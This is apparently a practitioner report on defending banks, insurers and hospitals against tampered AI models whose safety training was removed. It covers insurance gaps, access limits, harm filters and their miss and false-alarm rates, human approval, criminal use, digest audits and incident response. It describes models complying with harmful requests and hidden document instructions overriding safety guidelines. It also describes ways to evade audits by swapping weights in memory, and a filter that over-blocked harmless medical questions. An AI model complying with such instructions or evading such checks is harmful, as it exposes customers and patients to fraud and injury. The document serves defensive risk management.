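For a bank, the insurer Berkley's exclusion could matter more, because general liability policies rarely cover purely financial losses. Berkley wrote it for policies that cover directors and officers, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. It excludes claims over the use of AI, poor AI policies and failure to recognise a third party's AI-made content. A bank with this exclusion could lose cover for a claim that it should have spotted a fraudster's AI-written messages.

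### Which policies may pay

| Policy | When it may pay | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage or defamation | Generative AI exclusions and purely financial losses |
| Cyber | A data breach or an intrusion into the organisation's systems | A model that misbehaves without a security breach |
| Professional liability | Claims by clients or patients over faulty services | AI exclusions, or limits on claims involving third-party tools |
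| Technology errors and omissions | Claims against a company that supplies technology | A deployer normally uses technology and does not supply it |
| Directors and officers | Claims that managers failed to oversee AI | Broad AI exclusions |
| Crime | Money stolen by deception | Low limits, or conditions on checking payment changes |
| Specialist AI | A model that performs below an agreed level | Few buyers so far, and cover that depends on a prior assessment |

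Whether an insurance policy pays can depend on how the unsafe copy arrived. A cyber policy might cover the investigation if an intruder replaced an insurer's approved model with an unsafe copy, but it might not if an engineer downloaded the same copy by mistake, because there may have been no security breach. Honigman cites early reports that one in five commercial insurers had an AI-related loss in 2025, and that only about half of those losses were fully covered.

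Specialist AI insurance policies are still new. Armilla, which sells AI cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a model before covering it, and its policy can pay if performance later falls well below the assessed level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, links its cover to an audit against its own standard. Both approaches depend on knowing which model the assessor examined. If the organisation has since changed the model, the insurer could argue that the policy doesn't cover the changed version.

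Insurers have no standard list of required evidence, so an organisation should be ready to provide its model inventory, the digests or snapshot names of its approved models, test results, supplier contracts, and a record of past incidents and human approvals. It should answer the application cautiously, because falsely stating that it verifies every model could let the insurer reduce a payment or cancel the policy. Admitting that something is unknown might only raise the premium. After an incident, the organisation should notify its insurers promptly, because many policies make this a condition of cover.

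### A worked example: a $3 million loss

Suppose the supplier's hosting company replaces the model behind the invented insurer's customer chatbot with an unsafe copy, and fraudsters get the chatbot to change customers' bank details. This causes the $3 million loss estimated earlier: $2 million in customers' claims, $700,000 for the investigation and repairs, and $300,000 in lost business.

The supplier charges $250,000 a year and has capped its liability at two years' fees, or $500,000. The company's professional liability policy would normally pay customers' claims above a $250,000 deductible, but it contains a broad AI exclusion. The company therefore recovers at most $500,000 of the $3 million loss and bears at least $2.5 million itself.

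The table shows how the result changes if one fact is different, assuming the supplier's payment goes first towards losses that no policy covers.

| Situation | Supplier pays | Insurance pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap and exclusion both apply | $500,000 | $0 | $2.5 million |
| Supplier is insolvent, or the company can't prove a breach | $0 | $0 | $3 million |
| A cyber policy covers the investigation and repairs, less a $200,000 deductible | $500,000 | $500,000 | $2 million |
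| Contract has a separate $2 million cap for model substitution | $2 million | $0 | $1 million |
| Professional policy has no AI exclusion | $500,000 | $1.75 million | $750,000 |
| Chatbot can't change bank details, so the loss is only $1 million | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |

These figures also show how much better terms are worth. At the guessed 2% yearly chance of an incident, raising the cap to $2 million would save the company an average of $30,000 a year (0.02 × $1.5 million). Removing the exclusion would save an average of $35,000 a year (0.02 × $1.75 million). The company should be reluctant to pay much more than these amounts for either change, unless it thinks an incident is more likely or it could not survive a $2.5 million loss.

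On the same guess, stopping the chatbot from changing bank details would save $40,000 a year. Unlike the higher cap, this saving doesn't depend on proving which model was running or on the supplier being able to pay.

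## Safeguards that do not rely on the model refusing

An organisation should plan as if its model will comply with any request. Checks on files and hosted services can miss an unsafe copy, and contracts and insurance may leave most of a loss uncovered. The strongest protection is to limit what the model can read and do, because these limits work whether or not the model refuses. Filters and human reviewers catch some of what remains, but both can miss wrong advice that sounds reasonable. The useful defences against outsiders with unsafe copies are mostly ordinary fraud controls.

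A model may fail to refuse dangerous requests even when nobody has set out to make it unsafe. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models 1,100 dangerous medical requests, on subjects such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. A Llama model with 8 billion weights gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. One version retrained for medicine did so for 61.2%, and another for 4.8%. A hospital could buy the less safe version in good faith as a specialist product.

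### Controlling who can change the weights

At a hypothetical insurer, six engineers can each replace or retrain the model that summarises claims. If each has a 1% chance a year of installing an unsuitable file, the chance of at least one such installation is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. If a second person reviewed each file before installation and caught four in five of the unsuitable ones, that chance would fall to about 1.2%.

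To get this benefit, the insurer has to separate the people who build new versions from those who approve them. Engineers can work freely in a test area but can't write to the folder that the live system uses. Before a release, someone outside the team reviews the test results and checks that the file's digest matches that of the file tested. An automated process then copies the file to the live folder. For emergencies, the insurer can keep an account that bypasses this process, provided that it takes two people to unlock and each use triggers an alert.

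Access limits need to cover programs as well as people. NIST (2026) advises in a draft outline that organisations consider giving separate identities to the programs that train, run and monitor a model, and restricting each to the data and model files it needs. The program that answers customers needs to read the model's weights but not change them, so it can be given read-only access. An intruder who took over that program could then misuse the model but couldn't replace it.

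NIST also warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour. The approval process should therefore cover hidden instructions, filter settings and software updates as well as weights. The outline is for predictive AI, such as a system that ranks job applicants, and NIST plans a separate volume for generative AI. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), still had no draft of that volume in October 2026. The advice is easy to apply to generative AI because it concerns access to files, but NIST does not report how many incidents it prevents.

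### Blocking unapproved models

An organisation can set its servers to load only files whose digests are on the approved list. It can also block programs that run models on staff computers and block unapproved hosted AI services on its network. Only the team that checks new models then needs access to the public sites that distribute them.

Blocking only Hugging Face would leave users an easier way to get unsafe models. 10a Labs found public applications built on such models. Of these applications, 43% mentioned a popular program for running models locally, which has its own catalogue, and only 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that a third of the unsafe models it identified had spread to five other platforms.

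None of this stops an employee from using a personal laptop, so the organisation still has to search for unapproved tools. It should also give staff with a legitimate need, such as fraud researchers, an isolated machine for the work, because otherwise they have a reason to evade the block.

### Limiting data and actions

Suppose a customer asks the insurer's chatbot for a neighbour's policy. A model with intact safety training would probably refuse, while an unsafe copy might try to help. If the chatbot can search every policy, the outcome depends on the model. The insurer can avoid this by having a separate program fetch the records using the logged-in customer's identity. The database then rejects the request for the neighbour's policy, however the model words it.

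The model can propose an action, such as changing an address, and an ordinary program can check it against fixed rules before carrying it out. The rules can list the permitted actions, cap the amount of money involved and limit how many changes one account can make in a day. The model should never hold a password or key that lets it bypass the program.

These limits also reduce the harm from instructions that an attacker hides in a document. FINOS warns that malicious content in a bank's own document collection can make a model ignore its safety guidelines. If the claims summariser can only read one file and write one summary, a hidden instruction can spoil that summary but can't send the file to a stranger. The model can still make mistakes in the tasks it is allowed to do, such as giving wrong answers to questions about cover.

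### How well filters work

A filter is usually a second, smaller model that reads requests, answers or both, and scores them for harm. The organisation sets a threshold and blocks or reviews anything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates such safeguards as useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, even though anyone who controls the whole system can switch them off. An organisation should therefore run its filter as a separate service that the engineers who manage the model can't switch off.

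*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent results for general harms. Its filter scores each text separately for 14 types of harm. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe items, it caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. The next best of the seven other models caught 66.1% and 65.7%. The researchers built both the filter and the main test, so an independent test might show a smaller lead.

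A harmful request can look innocent, but an unsafe copy that complies with it has to put the harmful material in its answer, where a filter may still detect it. An organisation that can use only one filter should probably apply it to the answers. If it filtered both requests and answers, and the two filters' mistakes were unrelated, only about 1.5% of harmful exchanges would get past both (the product of their miss rates, 0.214 × 0.068). The true share is probably higher, because harmful requests that are hard to detect often get answers that are also hard to detect.

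Results in specialist fields vary much more. Li and colleagues tested four filters on their dangerous medical requests and on 1,000 harmless clinical questions. The bank results come from *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), which used material from four exercises in which people tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. It measured false alarms separately, on 649 normal business queries.

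| Filter | Field | Harmful requests caught | Harmful responses caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | General | 78.6% | 93.2% | Up to 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Medical | 98.6% | Not measured | 7.4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | Medical | 96.6% | Not measured | 3.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Medical | 94.9% | Not measured | 5.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Medical | 46.0% | Not measured | 0.2% |
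| Llama Guard 3, normal settings | Financial | 22% | 12% | 0.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B, with financial categories added | Financial | 35% | 25% | 32.8% |

The medical percentages are calculated from Li and colleagues' counts, because the percentages they published for Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma are higher than those counts support.

The filters did poorly on financial risks mainly because their developers trained them to recognise content such as violence and hate speech. A bank also needs to catch leaks of confidential information, improper investment advice and market manipulation. Describing these categories in the filter's instructions helped ShieldGemma catch more, but it then flagged almost a third of normal business queries. These filters date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A bank can't infer that from the Iris results, because that test didn't measure these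 financial risks.

False alarm rates also differ widely between products. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested filters against the rules of FINRA, which oversees US brokers, and found averages from 0% to 74.7%. A filter that never flags anything would also score 0%, so a bank should consider this rate only together with the share of harmful content the filter catches.

Even a 5% false alarm rate creates a lot of work. If a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day and 10 are harmful, a filter that matched the Iris results would catch about nine of them and flag about 500 safe ones. Reviewing every flagged answer for two minutes would take about 17 hours a day. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter that reports the type of harm and its confidence. The organisation can then block the clearest cases automatically and send doubtful ones to a stronger filter or a person.

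Blocking can itself cause harm in health care. For example, Llama Guard wrongly blocked a harmless question about relieving breathing distress in dying patients. When Li and colleagues put this filter in front of the ordinary Llama model, unsafe answers to the dangerous requests fell from 1.6% to 0.1%. But the score for safe and useful guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100, because the filter mostly refused. Someone who asks about an overdose may need urgent help, so a hospital's filter should at least return a message that explains how to get it.

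Filters that read conversations may also miss harmful actions. Ovalle and colleagues intend theirs for English conversations and leave records of AI agents using other software to future work. A payment instruction may contain only a name, an amount and an account number, which look the same whether the payment is honest or fraudulent.

### Human approval

Payments, claims decisions and clinical orders can do serious damage and may be hard to reverse, so a person should approve them before they take effect. The approval has to happen in a system the model doesn't control. A bank's payment system, for example, can require an employee's own login before it releases money, so that text from the model can't count as approval.

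The approver also needs evidence that doesn't come from the model, because someone who sees only the model's summary has to rely on its account of the facts. A payments clerk should compare the account number with the supplier's existing record. A claims handler should open the medical report before rejecting a claim, and a doctor should check a proposed drug against the patient's notes.

Employees check each payment less carefully when they have too many to approve. An employee who approves 200 payments in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. A bank could let small payments to established recipients go through under fixed rules and have its staff focus on new recipients, changed details and large sums.

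*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 101 US physicians worked through written cases based on real requests for specialist advice. The physicians produced better treatment plans with access to AI than without it, but they often left out good recommendations that the AI had made. The trial did not measure how often physicians asked to approve an altered model's orders would stop a dangerous one.

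A second model can help with the review. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than models from a single company reviewing their own work, though the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. Using another company's model also makes it less likely that both models have lost their safety training in the same way.

### A bank case: the invented bankruptcy

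FINOS gives a hypothetical example in which a model summarising a loan application wrongly states that the applicant has been bankrupt, and the bank then unfairly refuses the loan.

Most of the safeguards above would not prevent this. The model was allowed to read the application and was meant to summarise it. A filter would not flag an ordinary sentence about someone's finances that contains nothing offensive or confidential. The loan officer makes the final decision, but a past bankruptcy is a plausible reason to refuse, so the officer may not look any further.

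The bank can prevent this error by copying bankruptcy records directly from the credit report without using a model. It can also require the summary to link each important fact to a page in the file, though someone still has to open the page. Neither measure helps much when the model describes a real fact misleadingly, for instance by calling one late payment "a history of missed payments".

An unaltered model can make the same mistake, so the error wouldn't show that the bank was running an unsafe copy. But some ways of removing safety training make a model's answers less accurate, and the bank could expect more such errors if its copy had been altered this way.

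### A health case: the missing test

Wu and colleagues also tested 24 mainstream AI models and medical tools, none of them unsafe copies, on the same kind of medical case. Following the systems' recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test.

Suppose a model recommends a suitable drug for a patient but leaves out the blood test that would show whether the drug is safe for them. Every sentence in the answer is correct, so a filter has nothing to flag. The prescription looks sensible, so the doctor reviewing it may not notice that the test is missing. Limiting the model's actions doesn't help either, because the doctor places the order.

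A hospital could ask doctors to write down their own plan before they see the model's. In the trial, adding all the AI's suggestions to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians' or the AI's plans alone. This means physicians and the AI made different mistakes, so comparing their plans should expose some of them. For common drugs, the ordering system can also enforce the required test, regardless of what the model wrote.

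Doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of the cases, a higher share than for any of the AI systems. A hospital that responded to these risks by withdrawing the tool might harm more patients, especially where specialists are scarce.

### What is known about criminal use of unsafe copies

Internal controls cannot stop a criminal from running an unsafe copy at home. The criminal can also rehearse an attack on a private copy of the organisation's model before trying it on the real system.

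The evidence so far shows what criminals can obtain and what they discuss, but little about the damage they do. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* linked unsafe models to 52 web applications and 229 open-source applications. It also found 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums. Forum members mainly used the models for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members showed newcomers how to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots.

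The study's count of unsafe models uses a broader definition than this report's. The count includes the original base release of Mistral 7B, which never had safety training and accounted for more than 19 million downloads. Including popular general-purpose models like this makes criminal use look larger than it is.

For phishing, in which criminals use fake messages or websites to steal passwords or money, the link is less direct. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites earlier research on 212 malicious AI services, which offered to write phishing emails, build phishing websites and produce code for attacks. Some of these services ran on unsafe models. The research shows that criminals sell such help, but not how many people the messages deceived.

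10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that people had built with unsafe models. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. The other 1,232 could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The applications included 257 cybersecurity tools and nine dedicated malware generators. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140 to 188 a month by late 2025.

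The 25% figure describes published code rather than attacks, and some of the applications may have no users. The malicious category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that specifically exploits the lack of safety measures. As with the company's count of models, an AI model sorted the applications and no human checked the results. The figure is good evidence that some developers build openly criminal tools on unsafe copies, but a bank can't use it to estimate its own chance of being attacked.

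### Losses from AI fraud in general

Reports on AI fraud cover much more than models with their safety measures removed. Benda (2026), testifying to the US Senate for the American Bankers Association, described criminals using AI to write polished scam messages, create fake identity documents and automate attempts to take over accounts. Benda did not say which models they used.

Many of these attacks don't need an unsafe copy. A message that asks a customer to confirm a delivery address looks harmless, so a model with its safety training intact may write it. Fake voices and videos come from other kinds of AI, which counts of unsafe language models mostly leave out. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 79% of financial institutions experienced fraud attempts in the past year, but that figure doesn't show how many attempts involved AI or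 an unsafe copy.

A bank can rarely tell which model produced a message, and the same defensive controls apply whether it came from an unsafe copy, an ordinary chatbot or a person.

### Stronger identity checks

Many organisations still confirm a customer's identity with a code sent by text message. A fraudster can build a convincing copy of a bank's website, ask the customer for the code and enter it on the real site within seconds. ISACA's *Future Proof Access* recommends replacing these codes with hardware security keys or similar methods for financial accounts and for staff with special access.

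Passkeys work on the same principle as hardware keys, and Biometric Update's *Passkeys offer potential solution to increased deepfake attacks on financial services* presents them as a defence against AI impersonation. The customer's device holds a private key and uses it to sign a fresh challenge from the bank's website. The key works only with the genuine web address, so even if a persuasive message leads the customer to a fake site, the site receives nothing the fraudster can reuse.

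The evidence for this measure is fairly strong, though it predates today's AI. Google reported in 2019 that text-message codes stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones, while security keys stopped all of them. Account recovery remains a weakness, because a caller who persuades the help desk to register a new device no longer needs the key. ISACA advises organisations to design the recovery process before they issue keys, because lost or forgotten keys are the most common difficulty in adopting them. Passkeys also can't protect a customer whom a fraudster has persuaded to send money.

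Opening an account remotely requires other checks, because a new customer has no passkey yet. A joint paper by the American Bankers Association and two partner groups covers this problem. According to Biometric Update's *Better Identity Coalition partners on gen AI fraud threat mitigation guidance*, more than 130 experts contributed to the paper, which recommends tools such as biometrics and liveness detection, a test of whether a real person is in front of the camera. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that the paper also sets out 10 attack tactics and a scale for judging how mature a firm's identity controls are. The recommendations are informed advice and are not backed by any measured reduction in fraud.

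### Call-backs and delays

When someone asks to change the bank details for a payment, an employee should confirm the request by calling a phone number already on record, not one given in the message. This works even if the email is perfectly written or the voice is cloned, because the fraudster doesn't receive the call. It fails if the fraudster has already changed the phone number on record, so a recent change of contact details should trigger an extra check.

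No published trial seems to have measured how much call-backs reduce losses, but they are cheap enough to justify without one. If the insurer handles 2,000 changes of bank details a year, each call takes 10 minutes and staff time costs $40 an hour, the calls cost about $13,300 a year. Preventing one $200,000 fraud every 15 years would cover that cost.

Jagtiani and colleagues argue that the main challenge in AI fraud is now gaining time to respond before the damage occurs, rather than predicting it perfectly. A bank could, for example, hold the first large payment to a new account for a day. This gives the customer time to reconsider and the bank time to investigate, but it also delays legitimate payments, so it suits unusual payments better than routine ones.

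### Staff exercises and shared warnings

Training staff to spot phishing emails is popular but has a weak record. Researchers at the University of California San Diego sent simulated phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of the university's health system over eight months. Trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7% less often than untrained ones. AI makes scams harder to spot because, as Benda points out, the messages no longer contain the awkward phrasing that used to give them away.

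Exercises are probably more useful for practising a procedure than for teaching people to spot fakes. A hospital could send its finance team an urgent request, apparently from a director, to pay a supplier at a new account. The exercise would test whether staff made the call-back and reported the request, even if the message looked perfect. Managers need to take part too, since staff will skip the call if they expect it to annoy a director.

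Organisations can also warn each other. On 12 June 2026 the US Treasury issued guidance on when financial institutions may share customer information about suspected fraud and other crimes in real time, with protection from liability (NTD, *Treasury Broadens Bank Data-Sharing Rules to Target Fraud*, 2026). If one bank finds an account that receives stolen money, others can stop payments to it the same day. The most useful details to share are account numbers, phone numbers and web addresses, which other banks can block without knowing which model the fraudster used. The guidance is too recent for there to be evidence of its effect on losses. Because it applies to financial institutions, a hospital would need another channel, such as the health sector's information-sharing group.

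## Auditing the controls and responding to a suspected unsafe copy

An audit tests whether controls work in practice. An organisation may keep a list of approved digests that nobody compares with the files in use, or require two people to approve each model but let busy teams skip the second approval. The most valuable step for catching an unsafe copy is to recompute the running file's digest and compare it with the approved one. Few certificates or supplier reports cover this check. If the digests differ, the organisation should isolate the system before looking for a harmless explanation, partly because one reporting deadline that may apply is only four hours.

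### What to request and which checks to repeat

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes a set of controls called the AI Controls Matrix, with audit instructions for each type of company. Under its *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, an auditor confirms that a deployer checks a model's integrity before deployment, at least once a year, and after every update. The auditor also looks for a procedure for failed checks.

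A yearly check is too rare for an important system. If someone replaced a file at a random moment between checks, the replacement would run for six months on average before the next check. The matrix sets a stricter standard for signatures, under which organisations should verify them whenever a model changes hands or a program loads it from storage. Deployers should check digests just as often.

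Documents show what somebody recorded, so the auditor should repeat the main checks to see whether the records are still true.

| Control | What to request | What the auditor repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The list of models and the date of the last search | A search of a few servers and cloud accounts |
| File integrity | Approved digests and the log of past checks | The digest of the running file, computed with the auditor's own tool |
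| Origin | The download record and the developer's signature | Verification with the developer's published key |
| Access to weights | The names of everyone who can change them | An attempt to write to the live folder from an ordinary engineer's account |
| Hosted model | The contract, snapshot name and change notices | A comparison of the agreed snapshot with the one in recent logs |
| External safeguards | Filter settings and approval rules | A forbidden action, attempted with test records |

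The auditor should take the approved digest from a system that the model's administrators can't change.

Internal auditors don't need to rerun every safety test. The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, but its division of work is still sensible. Internal audit generally judges whether model risk practices are rigorous and effective, while others do the validation. The guidance also calls for reviewers to have the expertise, independence and standing to get problems fixed. An auditor who reports to the head of AI engineering would lack that independence.

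### Tracing one deployment from approval to the running file

Before choosing what to examine, the auditor should check that the inventory is complete. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommend comparing a developer's inventory with its training logs and deployment systems. A deployer's auditor can do the same with download logs and cloud bills.

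The auditor then picks one deployment and follows it through the records:

1. Find the approval, including the exact version, the stated use, the test results and the people who signed it off.
2. Recompute the digest of the master copy and compare it with the approved one.
3. Find the log entry that shows who or what copied the file to the live server, and when.
4. Recompute the digest of the file on that server.
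5. Confirm that the running program loaded this file and no extra weights.
6. Compare the template, hidden instructions and filter settings with the approved versions.
7. Find a recent answer in the logs and check which model version produced it.

The fifth step is easy to overlook. A program normally keeps the weights in memory after loading them, so someone could load an unsafe copy and then put the approved file back on the disk. The file's digest would then match while the unsafe copy kept running. The auditor can compare the time the program started with the time the file last changed, or watch staff restart the program from the verified file.

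The auditor should also choose a running program and look for its approval, because this can reveal models that nobody approved. Starting from approvals reveals approved models that have changed.

For a hosted model, the auditor can trace the snapshot name from the contract to the organisation's settings and logs, but then has to rely on the supplier. The provider guidelines call for logs that record the model version, time and request number for each answer. A supplier that keeps such logs can state which version produced a disputed answer, although the customer can't verify the entry.

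### How much a clean sample shows

Suppose an organisation has 400 deployments, each running a model from a file. An auditor chooses 60 at random, recomputes their digests and finds that all 60 match. If D of the 400 were altered, the chance that the sample would miss every one of them is:

(340 ÷ 400) × (339 ÷ 399) × (338 ÷ 398) × …, with D terms in all

Each term is the chance that one more altered deployment is among the 340 that the auditor did not check. With 18 altered deployments, the product is 5.0%, and with 19 it is 4.2%. The auditor can therefore rule out 19 or more with 95% confidence. Up to 18 deployments, or 4.5% of the total, could still be altered, though the real number may well be zero.

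Larger samples lower the limit slowly. The auditor would need to check 180 deployments to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of five altered ones, and 380 if only one were altered.

Checking the digests of all 400 is usually better, because software can do it. At the speed Dhekne measured, 400 models with 8 billion weights each would take about 5.6 hours of computer time. Sampling makes more sense for work that takes up people's time, such as tracing a deployment through its records.

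The calculation also assumes that the check is reliable and that the deployments are chosen at random. If a test caught only half of the altered models, as a test of a hosted service might, more than 35 of the 400 could be altered even after 60 clean results. If the AI team chose the 60 deployments itself, the result would show little about the rest. Sampling from the inventory also cannot find models that are missing from it.

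### Testing whether staff notice a wrong digest

An automatic warning helps only if somebody acts on it. The auditor can test whether anyone does by using a copy of the approved model with one word of its descriptive text changed. The weights are identical, so the file is harmless, but its digest no longer matches the approved model's.

The auditor submits the file as a routine update, in a test area with no customer data. A few people know about the exercise, including someone who can stop it. The auditor records whether the software blocked the file, whether anyone reported the mismatch and how long that took.

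The worst result would be for an engineer to assume the record was out of date and replace the approved digest with the new one. If the file were an unsafe copy, it would then pass every later check. Organisations can prevent this by requiring a second person, outside the AI team, to approve any change to the list of digests.

A few successful tests don't prove much. If staff noticed the file in five tests out of five, the auditor could be 95% confident only that they would notice at least 55% of such files. Ten successes out of ten would raise that figure to 74%. The Cloud Security Alliance also suggests measuring the share of real incidents that an organisation detects itself rather than hears about from outsiders.

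### What certificates and reports examine

An organisation can't inspect every supplier, so it often relies on other people's assessments. These vary in who carries them out and how closely the assessor examines the model.

A supplier questionnaire is the cheapest way to check a supplier's controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's version has 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review (2026), and the matrix behind it includes 13 model-security controls that cover model integrity and the protection of weights. These questions address model identity more directly than most certificates do. But Tripwire says the questionnaire suits both self-assessment and outside evaluation, so a "yes" may be only the supplier's claim. The buyer should ask to see a recent digest check.

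An outside body awards an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate if an organisation has suitable policies, responsibilities and risk assessments for managing AI within a stated scope. The standard covers the life cycle of AI systems and relations with suppliers. It does not specifically require an organisation to compare the model file it is running with the approved one, so an organisation could hold a valid certificate while one of its servers ran an unsafe copy.

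In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a supplier's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers how they worked over a period. Change management is part of the criteria, so the auditor might test how the supplier approves new model weights. However, the supplier writes the description of the system being examined and may leave out the company that hosts its model.

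The AICPA is revising these criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the October draft adds points on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and data poisoning, among other topics. The listed topics do not include model identity, though monitoring could reveal some changes to a model. If the AICPA approves the draft, it will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027.

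In health care, the best-known certification comes from HITRUST, a US standards organisation that added an AI security assessment to its general security programme in late 2024. The assessment covers subjects such as AI inventories, access and supply chains. An assessor could examine a model's origin under these headings, but a hospital could not learn from a certificate which weights its supplier is running today.

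| Assurance | Who does the work | Does it examine model identity? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The organisation's own auditors | Yes, if they recompute digests |
| Supplier questionnaire | Usually the supplier | It can ask, but may get an untested answer |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outside certification body | Not directly; it covers the management of AI |
| SOC 2 Type II report | An accounting firm | Only if the tests include changes to the weights |
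| HITRUST certification | An outside assessor | Perhaps in part, through its AI controls |

Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a certification in October for the business risks of AI systems and agents. It may turn out to be more specific than older options, but it is too new to have a record of finding faults.

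The deployer should check that any report a supplier provides covers the right product, the company that runs the model and the current period. For example, a report on a period that ended in March does not cover a model the supplier installed in June.

### What the six AI companies' auditors would not tell a deployer

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will also form an internal safety team by that date and have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline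 to finish.

These audits could improve the models that deployers buy. But an auditor examining OpenAI's safety practices would not normally check what a reseller serves under OpenAI's name. Meta, Google and Nvidia also publish weights, and an audit of the developer can't cover a copy that someone else downloaded and altered. The announced controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is a different problem from running the wrong version.

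Neither account mentions a duty to publish the findings, so a bank might learn only that its developer has an auditor. The bank could ask the developer whether the auditor compares the snapshot that customers receive with the one in the published safety evaluation. No developer in *Silent Updates* let outsiders confirm that the two match, but an auditor with inside access could do so.

### How well audits find faults

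No published study seems to have measured how often an audit catches an altered model. Research on AI audits is mostly at an earlier stage. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed work on audits of whole AI systems and found that more than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals and that most had no external, independent auditor.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate the chance that an audit of an AI agent will expose a fault the organisation missed:

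chance of exposure = chance the auditor reports it × chance the auditor catches it × whether the necessary evidence exists

In one scenario, an internal audit with ordinary logs uses an AI reviewer from the same model family as the agent. It exposes 5.9% of the faults of two types and none of the faults of two other types, which would show up only in tamper-evident records. The paper assumes the inputs to this calculation, so the percentages are not evidence about real audits. Record-keeping matters in the formula because, if no record of a file replacement exists, the last term is zero and a better auditor won't help.

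More thorough audits can also miss problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes several levels of audit for AI developers and lists what each would miss. An audit at one level can't detect sophisticated fraud, long-running concealment or problems in systems outside the sample. An audit at a more demanding level could still miss collusion between several parties or tampering with the monitoring systems.

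Evidence from workplace fraud also suggests that organisations should expect only modest results from audits. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 study, tips uncovered 43% of cases, internal audits 14% and external audits 3%. These percentages cover only detected frauds, so they don't measure how likely an audit is to detect a fraud. But they are a good reason to make it easy for engineers to report a suspicious model file without blame.

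HITRUST reported that only 0.59% of the environments it had certified suffered a breach in 2024. Careful organisations are more likely to seek certification, so certification itself may not explain the low rate. The figure also excludes harm that did not involve a breach.

An assurance report may even be fabricated. In March 2026 the anonymous writer DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of producing false evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, a security standard. DeepDelver's *Delve* alleges that the company drafted auditors' conclusions in advance and that some audit firms simply approved them. According to *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by the compliance software company Captain Compliance, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports allegedly shared the same standard text.

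These remain allegations, and identical wording alone would not prove fraud, because audit reports use a lot of standard language. Conclusions written before the auditor had any evidence would be much more serious. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may bear the legal risk. A deployer can reduce this risk by contacting the audit firm directly and asking the supplier for the evidence behind one or two important controls.

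### The order of the response

When an audit, an automatic check or an employee finds a file that doesn't match, the organisation should first isolate the system by disconnecting it from the network and revoking its passwords and keys. Staff should leave the machine switched on, because its memory may contain the weights the program loaded. With a hosted service, the organisation can only block its own connection.

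Isolating a suspect copy is easier if staff can do the work without the model for a few days. If a hospital can't safely withdraw a tool immediately, it could stop the tool from placing orders and have clinicians check every answer until a replacement is ready.

Staff should next preserve the evidence by copying the suspect file, the memory, the settings and the logs to storage that the AI team can't alter, and recording the digest of each copy. They should not overwrite the suspect file with the approved one, because that would destroy the best evidence of what happened. They should also stop any automatic deletion of logs and ask the supplier in writing to keep its own logs.

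To identify the source, investigators compare the suspect file's digest with those of earlier versions and public files, and find out which account wrote the file to the server. They should also search other machines for the same digest, since an engineer who installed the wrong file on one machine may have installed it on others.

Organisations also need to establish what the model did and who was affected. They need to examine the period from the last successful check to the model's isolation. Logs should show what the model read, what it answered and which actions it took. Even if nobody sent the unsafe copy a harmful request, its ordinary answers may have been less accurate.

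The organisation can then restore the approved version from the master copy, on a clean machine with new passwords. If it restores the model before finding the source of the unsafe copy, an intruder who still has access could replace the model again. If the source remains unknown, the organisation should give the restored system fewer permissions and check the model's digest every time it loads.

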